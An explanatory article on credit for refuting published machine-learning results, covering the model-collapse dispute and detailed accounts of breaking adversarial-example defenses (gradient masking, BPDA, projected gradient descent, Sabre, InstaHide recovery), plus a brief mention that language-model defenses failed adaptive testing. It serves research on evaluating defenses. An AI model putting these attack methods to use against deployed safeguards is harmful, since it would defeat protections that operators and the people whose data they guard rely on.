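# Prestige and Rewards for Breaking Published Results in Machine Learning

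## What it means to break a published result

Machine learning researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and some of the claims in them turn out to be wrong. What other researchers gain by finding the errors varies widely. In 2018 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave a best-paper award to work that broke a batch of recently published defenses against attacks on image classifiers, as its co-author Carlini recalls in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Some years later another researcher noticed that a paper proposing a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) had compared it with a poorly tuned version of the usual one. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, this researcher described the problem on Twitter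 but never wrote it up, having said publicly that the community would not value such a publication.

The difference comes partly from the kind of error each of them found and partly from how the field gives credit. Credit here means the acceptances, awards, citations, jobs and standing that a researcher gains from a piece of work.

### Attacks and defenses

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows how the classifier works can often make it return the wrong label by changing the picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A defense is a method meant to keep the classifier correct under attack. One common defense trains the classifier on altered pictures. Another tries to clean or reject suspicious pictures before they reach the classifier.

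A claim for a defense means little until its authors state a threat model: what the attacker may know and what the attacker may change. Some limit on change is unavoidable, since an attacker with none can simply swap the cat for a photograph of a truck. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, researchers often let the attacker shift each color value by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

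max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255, taken over every color value i.

The defense's score is its robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly under the strongest attack the rule permits. Nobody can try every permitted x′, so authors run the attacks they have and report the model's accuracy under those. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

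A threat model may restrict what the attacker knows, for instance to the model's answers and not its internals, but it must not restrict how the attacker carries out the attack. Carlini points out that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker take 100 steps to search for an adversarial example but forbids 1,000.

Evaluations need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. Carlini illustrates this with a toy cipher that shifts every letter forward 13 places, which an attacker can break by shifting them back 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security, because the attacker will now shift back 14. Defenses for image classifiers can fail in the same way, by stopping one existing attack algorithm without fixing the underlying weakness. Carlini estimated in 2018 that well over half of more than 200 papers on defenses had already dealt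 with attackers who use only existing algorithms, so one more such defense showed very little.

### Four kinds of adverse finding

A **break** is a concrete demonstration that a stated claim fails under the conditions it was made for. Suppose researchers report that a defense has 60% robust accuracy when each pixel may change by at most 8/255. An attacker breaks that claim by producing pictures within the limit that reduce the model's accuracy to 5%. Anyone can check the result by measuring the pixel changes and running the model on the pictures.

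Breaks also occur outside security. An influential OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula for how far a language model's distribution of answers moves when one draws n answers and keeps the best. According to the formula, the KL divergence, a standard measure of this distance, equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that later work showed this expression to be only a loose upper bound. The equality fails, for example, for a model that always gives the same answer. Choosing the better of two answers leaves its distribution unchanged, so the distance is zero, but the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19.

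A **refutation** is an argument or experiment showing that a paper's conclusion does not follow, even if its numbers can be reproduced. The mistuned optimizer comparison is one example. Another comes from brain-inspired AI, where a *Nature* paper and two conference papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in the mammalian brain. Critics, including Schaeffer, showed that the patterns came from the researchers' subtle design choices, not from the task. Rerunning the original code would presumably produce the patterns again, but it would not show that they develop naturally.

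A **failed replication** is an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a published result. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Other papers have cited it nearly 14,000 times, although its second author has said publicly that the results were not reproducible. The cause of the failure is usually unclear. The original result may be wrong, or the people repeating the work may have missed a detail that the paper left out.

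A **null result** is a study whose data don't support its own hypothesis. For example, a team expects a new training trick to improve a classifier, runs the comparison properly, and sees no difference. Null results differ somewhat from the rest because they need not challenge anyone else's claim.

### The dispute over model collapse

Real disputes are not always so easy to classify. "Model collapse" is the decay that researchers have predicted for generative models, the programs that produce text or images, when each generation trains on its predecessors' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described two stages. The model first loses the tails of the original data, meaning its rare cases. Later its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. The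 main cause is that each generation trains on a finite sample, so a rare value missing from one sample is lost to all later generations.

Their central theorem concerns a very simple generative model, a Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to a fixed number of data points. Each later generation is fitted only to the same number of new points drawn from the previous curve. As this repeats, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit. They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, over several generations, once with none of the original text and once with a random 10% of it in every round. The second setup relaxes the proof's assumption that each generation learns only from the previous model's output, and there they found "only minor degradation of performance".

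In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that new synthetic data replaces earlier data, since older text stays on the web when a new model comes out. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The larger training sets did not explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

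They also proved a version for linear regression, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after n generations the error is n times what it was after one. Under accumulation, the newest batch at generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool, and the squared error it adds shrinks by a factor of i². The total is then at most

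1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however long the process runs. The result was less clean for a type of image generator called a variational autoencoder. Trained on photographs of faces, it went on getting worse even with accumulation, though much more slowly, and it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, then studied three settings from the *Nature* paper. Models collapsed in all three when each generation's data replaced the earlier data, but in none when the data accumulated. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with n new points per generation, they found that the expected variance under accumulation settles at exactly the original variance multiplied by sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which is about 84% of the original with 10 points per generation and 98% with 100. When they let the data accumulate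 but trained each model on a sample of fixed size, performance worsened gradually and usually levelled off.

The critics refuted the step from the theorem to the forecast. The theorem covers a process in which the earlier data disappear, but Shumailov and colleagues had offered their account as a picture of "what happens in real life with the Internet", and the diagram they were describing adds each model's output to the earlier data. The theorem itself holds under its stated assumption. In Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of both critical papers, calls the theory about replacement sound. This was not a failed replication, because the critics also got the collapse when they replaced the data. Nor was it a null result, because their own hypothesis held up.

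The refutation is only partial, though. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves written that access to the original data is crucial, and Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, cited their 10% experiment as evidence for the critics' side. Some of the disagreement was also about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions across 28 publications. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group saw collapse because it counted any increase, while the other saw none because it required error to grow without limit. Even these critics expect models to lose some rare data, though they do not claim to know how much or how fast.

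*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a finding of collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In the paper's regression setting, synthetic data adds a term to the test error that does not shrink as the training set grows. With very large training sets, this term is roughly p²·D, where p is the synthetic share of the data and D measures the mismatch between real and synthetic data. The paper concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that more data eventually stops helping. But by the same formula, the added error at 1% is one ten-thousandth of that for purely synthetic data, so the limit is real but far from enough to make a model useless.

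The argument continues. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved for Gaussian data that adding any fixed share of new real data, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the true values, even when nobody can tell real data from generated data. Once more than half of each batch is generated, convergence slows as the real share shrinks. Under their test, which is stricter than the one Kazdan and colleagues used, a variance stuck forever at 84% of its true value would count as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and also recommends accumulating real data.

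### How researchers earn credit

The critics did reasonably well by the field's usual measures. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted their main paper in 2024, and ICML accepted *Collapse or Thrive* in 2025. Presenting new theorems and experiments along with the objection probably helped.

Acceptance of this kind is the basic unit of credit in machine learning. Researchers generally prefer the large annual conferences, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, to journals, because conferences review faster and draw more attention. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline. A few reviewers, mostly unpaid, score it within weeks, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, according to Schaeffer and colleagues.

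Most accepted papers get a poster session, where the authors answer questions. A small share become "spotlights", fewer become "orals" with a talk to a large audience, and a handful win a best-paper or outstanding-paper award. The 2018 award gave Carlini and his co-authors a second talk, which he used to explain how to test defenses properly. Papers then accumulate citations, which hiring committees use as a rough measure of influence.

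Reviewers judge soundness and clarity, but novelty most often decides whether a paper is accepted. It matters so much that researchers dispute each other's awards over it. When the optimization researcher Francesco Orabona objected to an ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper, he complained that its core contribution was eight years old. Corrections are at a disadvantage when judged on novelty. The optimizer finding, if written up, would have told readers that the method they already used was better than a recent paper had made it look.

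Credit is also hard to take back. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the big conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum to one. Journals have both. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrected one wrong symbol in the *Nature* paper's statement of its assumption, and the journal amended the article, though the change conceded nothing to the critics. When Carlini and two co-authors argued that the method in an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper on privacy did no better than a naive baseline, their response circulated as a preprint with no official link to the paper.

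Reviewers at leading computer security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, treat an attack as an ordinary kind of contribution. A paper can consist entirely of showing that a chip or an encryption scheme fails, without proposing a replacement. Reviewers still look for novelty in the attack, and they consider how realistic its assumptions are, how many systems it affects, and what designers should learn from it. They expect a clear threat model and, for flaws in products, advance notice to the manufacturer. Reviewers at machine learning conferences are more used to papers that propose a method and show it beating earlier ones, and may well ask what a paper without a method contributes. Research on adversarial examples drew people from both communities, and those from security brought the habit of attacking published work.

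## How defenses against adversarial examples were broken

Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses by May 2024, according to his own count in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. He and others have mostly used one general procedure, which they adapt to each defense.

### How an adaptive attack works

A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The attacker begins by choosing a loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about a picture. The usual first choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.01 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1.

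Next the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This is a list of numbers, one per color value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters, but here the model stays fixed and the picture changes. The attacker moves every color value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. With L for the loss and a maximum change of 8/255, one step is

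x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)))

where α is the step size, sign keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, and clip returns each value to within 8/255 of where it was in the original picture. On the 0 to 255 scale, a value that began at 100 and has reached 107 would go to 109 with a step of 2, and clip would bring it back to 108. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers call the method projected gradient descent.

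A gradient-based attack works only if the gradient indicates how to change the picture to fool the classifier. Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of eight levels before passing the picture to the classifier. A tiny change in a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the picture unchanged. The defense's developers can run the attack for a thousand steps, get the original pictures back, and report that the model is almost as accurate under attack as it is normally. Adversarial examples still exist, but this attack can't find them. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

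An adaptive attacker gets around the rounding step by replacing it with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. The image still goes forward through the real defense, and on the backward pass the attacker treats the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker can't get a useful gradient of f(g(x)), so they use the gradient of f at the point g(x) instead. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors are usually tolerable because g(x) is close to x. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They found that using the approximation in both directions worked far less well, and sometimes not at all.

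Other defenses hide the gradient with randomness, for instance by resizing the picture by a random amount each time. The gradient then changes from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. If a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, the attacker needs a loss that is lowest when a picture fools both the classifier and the detector.

### Defensive distillation and the detectors

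Defensive distillation was among the most promising early defenses. It involved training one network, then training a second of the same size to reproduce the probabilities the first gave to each label. In its inventors' tests, this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The protection was an unintended effect of rounding. During training, both networks divide their scores by a "temperature", often 100, before converting them into probabilities. The second network therefore learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. In normal use, the scores are no longer divided but are still large. Suppose an ordinary network gives "7" a score five points higher than "1" for some handwritten digit. Its probability for "1" is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its probability for "7". If the gap is 100 times larger, the ratio becomes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, and a computer storing numbers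 in the usual 32 bits rounds both the ratio and the gradient to zero.

In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid this by dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. With that and two other small changes to an existing attack, they made a distilled network misclassify 96.4% of digits as labels they chose, altering fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones.

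That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), two of the defense's inventors, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped a second existing attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method. Nobody had designed that attack with distillation in mind. Carlini and Wagner (2016) then built three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, one for each of three common ways to measure the size of a change. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every picture tested. Dividing the scores did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

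Since labelling adversarial examples correctly was proving hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew its type but not its trained parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the unaware attacker. Against the attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

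One of the detectors gave a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it on altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the whole eleven-label network, looking for changes that made it output a wrong digit instead of "adversarial". The attack worked every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

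### The ICLR 2018 defenses

The paper that won the 2018 award, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. It left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one with a weaker claim. Seven of the nine hid the gradient. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model used in each defense's own paper.

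The table gives four of the six, with the accuracy their authors reported under attack and the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defense | What it does to the picture | Reported | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
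| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to find a more typical picture nearby | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed averaging over many of the possible resizings as "computationally impossible", but an attack that did this broke the defense. Defense-GAN, the one defense only partly broken, still labelled 55% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. Calling one statistical method for spotting adversarial examples "broken" is a little unfair, because its developers said they had not intended it as a defense, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

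Both defenses that held up used adversarial training, the common method of training a model on altered pictures. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding another defense to adversarial training could make a model less accurate under attack. With thermometer encoding added, reported accuracy was 80%, but it fell to 30% under the new attack because the model had trained against an attack too weak to find its real mistakes.

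A paper's own results often show signs of hidden gradients. An attack that takes many steps should never do worse than one that takes a single step, and every attack should succeed if the attacker may change the picture without limit. An attacker who can see inside the model should also never do worse than one who can't, but the thermometer results failed this test. Adversarial examples built against a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

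In February 2019, Carlini, Athalye and several colleagues turned such tests into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It asks authors to run adaptive attacks on their own defenses and to release their code and trained models. It also warns that a defense could satisfy every item and still be ineffective.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defenses whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them. According to a companion blog post, Carlini (2020), *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, all but three of the thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack.

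"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defenses chosen to cover a variety of ideas, so its results don't estimate how often published defenses fail. It reports on every defense initially selected, so none was dropped because the researchers couldn't break it. Before publication, they contacted all thirteen teams behind the defenses, and twelve confirmed the attacks.

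One defense, k-Winners Take All, hid the gradient on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over a very short distance. The original evaluation used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

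"The Odds are Odd" proposed another defense, which added random noise to pictures and looked for those whose scores shifted unusually. The paper reported that this caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Existing attacks produced pictures that were suspiciously close to or far from the border between two labels. The new attack altered a picture until the model's scores for it were about the same as its scores for an ordinary picture with a different label. When the attack also adjusted for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

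In a third case, the code used a custom version of projected gradient descent that mistakenly left out the sign function. Without it, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the model is confident, so the attack barely changed the picture. The defense used the same code to judge how close a picture was to being mislabelled, so the omission probably weakened the defense too.

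The attacks did not reduce every defense's robust accuracy to zero. For one, a classifier built from adversarially trained detectors, it dropped from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could push it much lower. None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique. Defenders had often tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

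Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, and was disappointed. He noted that several papers had argued at length, but wrongly, that their defenses weren't hiding gradients. He explained that testing a defense properly is difficult, and that each of the large conferences was receiving 50 to 100 new defenses, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Researchers also had little reason to test their own defenses very hard, since someone who breaks their own defense after six months of work has nothing to publish.

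### An impossible claim at a security conference

In 2024, reviewers at a security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, also accepted a flawed defense called Sabre, which cleans up a picture before classifying it. The Sabre paper reported over 60% robust accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

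No defense can exceed 10% robust accuracy on ten equally common digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can turn every picture into the same medium grey square. The model has to give that square some label, and any label is right for only one picture in ten. The 2019 checklist had included a test for this, in which authors verify that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the attacker may make large changes.

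The paper had other odd results. On a set of speech recordings, it reported about 84% accuracy without an attack and about 96% under one. The researchers replied that their defense improves accuracy by removing noise. Carlini pointed out that leaving the recordings unaltered would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. In a longer account, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reports that he gave GPT-4 the checklist and an image from the paper, and that it identified both problems.

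Sabre had appeared robust because its test code misused BPDA, a technique for approximating gradients when a defense has no usable ones. Sabre's cleaning step already had a usable gradient, but the code replaced it with a much cruder approximation. Carlini removed the replacement by editing one line. Accuracy under attack on digits then fell below 5% at a pixel change of 0.3, and to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.

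The authors accepted this result and then changed the defense. Their first repair added a supposedly smooth version of rounding, a step the paper had never mentioned. A mistake in its formula made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples nearly everywhere. Carlini restored BPDA, this time where it was needed, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On images of digits, the repaired defense did worse than a 2017 defense that used only rounding.

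The authors responded that the CIFAR-10 version needed another adjustment. Carlini asked for it in six emails over six weeks, appealed to the conference's program chairs, and published his account in May 2024 without having received it. The new code arrived later that month, with about 300 lines changed. It rounded values to eight levels and appeared to reach 90% accuracy. Carlini then searched for adversarial examples with the rounding switched off and tested them with it switched back on, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

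A third repair, in June, removed the rounding. The standard attack then raised the model's accuracy to 100%, so Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. According to Carlini, the authors had by then told him both that rounding was essential to their original experiments and that they had used the version without it.

The same conference had accepted a similar paper the year before. It reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although a pixel can't change by more than 1. Carlini has since offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such paper at a top security conference before he does.

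### A break that was wrong

Attackers make mistakes too, and Carlini was involved in one of them. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defense that gives the classifier noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. It combines predictions from several layers of the network using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 labels. Attacks on their model also made changes that people could recognize, such as adding features of the target object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took these changes to be a side effect of robustness.

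That November, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce this and got inconsistent results, so he read their code. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of the picture it started from, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. When Fort ran the code, the largest change from the original grew from 8/255 to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. One of the resulting pictures was off by 83/255, which anyone could see. Because the pictures were outside the limit, the attack did not meet the definition of a break.

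Zhang agreed with the diagnosis in an email on December 10, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. They then corrected the paper and teamed up with a second group that had been testing the same defense. The new version is Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. A standard package of attacks, run with the code that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, left the model with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adaptive attacks cut these figures to 11% and 14%, on 100 test images from each dataset.

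The attackers mainly relied on removing CrossMax, which hid the gradient. They searched for adversarial examples on a version of the model that took a plain average of the layers, then tried those pictures on the real defense. They also averaged over the random noise. A separate check suggested that the original tests had been too weak. When Zhang and colleagues altered the model so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

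So the first version's conclusion mostly held up, but its numbers didn't. Fort still disputes how much robustness remains. He reported a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the model, which is compatible with 14% for the smaller one. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels, they made the same mistakes as the model, such as taking a house for a road. This is weak evidence, because he showed only two pictures and restricted the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in some of their own adversarial examples but not in others.

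They also recommended a simple safeguard that would have caught the error at once, and they used it for one of the corrected attacks. The attack program saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals and runs them through the unmodified defense.

### The same error in newer fields

Researchers now expect defenses for image classifiers to undergo adaptive testing, though many still do it badly. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, called the problem of adversarial examples "still largely unsolved" in the AI models that companies deploy. People who build defenses for other purposes have often had to relearn the need for adaptive testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that 12 recent defenses for language models failed under adaptive testing, although most of the original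 papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

The latest example comes from privacy research on model inversion attacks, in which someone with access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The standard attack uses an image generator and follows the gradient to find a face that the model confidently identifies as a particular person. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but they usually test them with this same attack at its published settings, even when the defense changes the gradients that the attack relies on.

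In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer tested nine defenses, along with undefended models and models trained by other common methods, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They made two simple changes to the model inversion attack, replacing its loss and multiplying its initial step size by ten. They measured leakage by how often a separate classifier recognized the reconstructed face as the right person. On one standard face dataset, leakage was 1.16 to 6.59 times what the usual test had found, and the defenses that had looked strongest tended to have the largest increases.

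The largest change was for NegLS, a defense that weakens the gradients the attack follows, whose leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Some of that increase came from a generally stronger attack, since leakage from an undefended model also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%. A fairer measure of the defense is the gap between the defended and undefended models, which shrank from about 72 percentage points to about 28. NegLS still offers some protection, but less than half of what the standard test had suggested.

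The measurement also depends on which classifier scores the reconstructed faces. When Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to score the same reconstructions from one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognized 43% of them and a more robust one recognized 90%. Researchers who rely on a single classifier can therefore overestimate how well a defense protects privacy, even if they test it with an adaptive attack.

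## What makes a research claim breakable

Attackers could break so many defenses partly because the people who built them had claimed something exact. Let x be a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier, and d a measure of the distance between two pictures, such as the largest change to any color value. The standard claim of robustness at x is

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = y,

where ε is the permitted change, for instance 8/255. A statement about every x′ is false if it fails for a single one, so its negation is

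there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

An attacker who finds such an x′ can post the file online, and anyone can then check the distance and the label without trusting the attacker or knowing how the search worked. Defenders have no equally short way to show that they are right. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and a limit of 8 steps up or down allows each up to 17 levels, so a defender may have to rule out about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures.

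Papers usually report accuracy on a whole test set. A robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 pictures means the statement above holds for 600 of them. An attacker breaks that claim by showing that the model fails on more than 400 pictures, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Each counterexample is still as easy to check as before.

### Conditions for a break

Readers can break a claim only if they know what counts as a successful attack. Misclassification is a clear criterion, but others are possible. A malware detector's developers, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and they need to say so before anyone attacks the detector.

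To be breakable, a robustness claim must state limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that claims without a threat model are often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. If authors leave the limits vague, they can answer every successful attack by saying they never meant to stop it. Stated limits also determine which attacks count as breaking the claim. Suppose a paper claims robustness to changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1.5. An attack that uses longer changes but keeps each pixel within 0.1 of its original value may be worth publishing, but it doesn't break the claim.

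Outsiders must also be able to run the system. Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy when no color value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access to the model. They say that releasing the code and the trained model is perhaps the most useful way to make such a claim testable. When they wrote, only four of the nine defenses they studied had complete code available. Defenders may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers newly drawn for each picture. A fixed secret vector added to every output would not stay secret, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

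Finally, the check should be easy to run and give the same result no matter who runs it. This also protects defenders. Fort, for example, showed that the first attack on his defense had exceeded the limit. Carlini has remarked that security researchers who think a result is wrong can just break it, while researchers in most other fields can only complain and hope that someone listens.

### InstaHide

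Privacy law can stop hospitals from pooling their patients' scans to train a model together. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each hospital disguise its scans before sharing them. The method blends a private picture with a second private one and several public ones, using random weights that add up to 1, and then multiplies each color value by 1 or −1 at random. It blends the private pictures' labels with the same weights and creates a new disguise for every round of training. On CIFAR-10, models trained this way reached about 90% accuracy. Ordinary training gave 95%, and a method based on differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person's data, gave 72%.

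In December 2020, InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in the Bell Labs Prize, which had 208 entries (Schultz, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, 2020). In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) called the award "a grave error", mainly because the paper called its algorithm private "without ever saying what that means". Differential privacy is defined to mean that nobody can tell from the output whether a particular person's data went in, so an attacker who can tell has broken the claim. An attacker of InstaHide could only guess at a definition, and the inventors could always reply that they had meant a different one.

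The complaint is slightly too strong. Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who holds many encodings of each picture, and they conjectured that it is hard to identify which encodings came from the same picture and hard to recover that picture. But they didn't say how hard, or how close the recovered picture had to be. For an attacker with a single encoding, they estimated an effort on the order of 10¹⁰ or more, based partly on a theorem about worst-case pictures. Carlini objected that such a theorem shows only that some pictures are hard to recover, while a privacy guarantee has to cover ordinary ones too.

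*InstaHide Challenge* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) made a break possible by publishing 5,000 encodings of 100 secret pictures and inviting others to recover them. The contest scored entries with SSIM, a standard measure of similarity that gives identical pictures a 1.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) first supplied the two missing definitions of privacy. They proved that no encoding useful for training can fully meet the stricter one, which requires that an attacker be unable to tell which of two datasets was encoded. The weaker one requires only that an attacker be unable to recover the pictures, and the team recovered all 100 in the contest.

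The researchers first took the absolute value of every color value, which cancels the random signs. Then they trained a neural network to predict whether two encodings share a private picture. It was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups. Each encoding contains two private pictures, so each picture appears in about 100 of the 5,000. The blended labels revealed most of the weights. With these, they solved for the 100 pictures that best explained all the encodings, treating the public pictures as noise that averages out.

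Carlini put the cost of the attack at under $20 of computing time. Two versions of it scored 0.79 and 0.90 on similarity, and a separate attack on a weak random number generator in the contest's code scored 0.98. If the attacker knows the public pictures, another attack needs only one encoding of a picture. It runs in linear time, which undercuts the estimate that an attacker would have to search through combinations of the public pictures.

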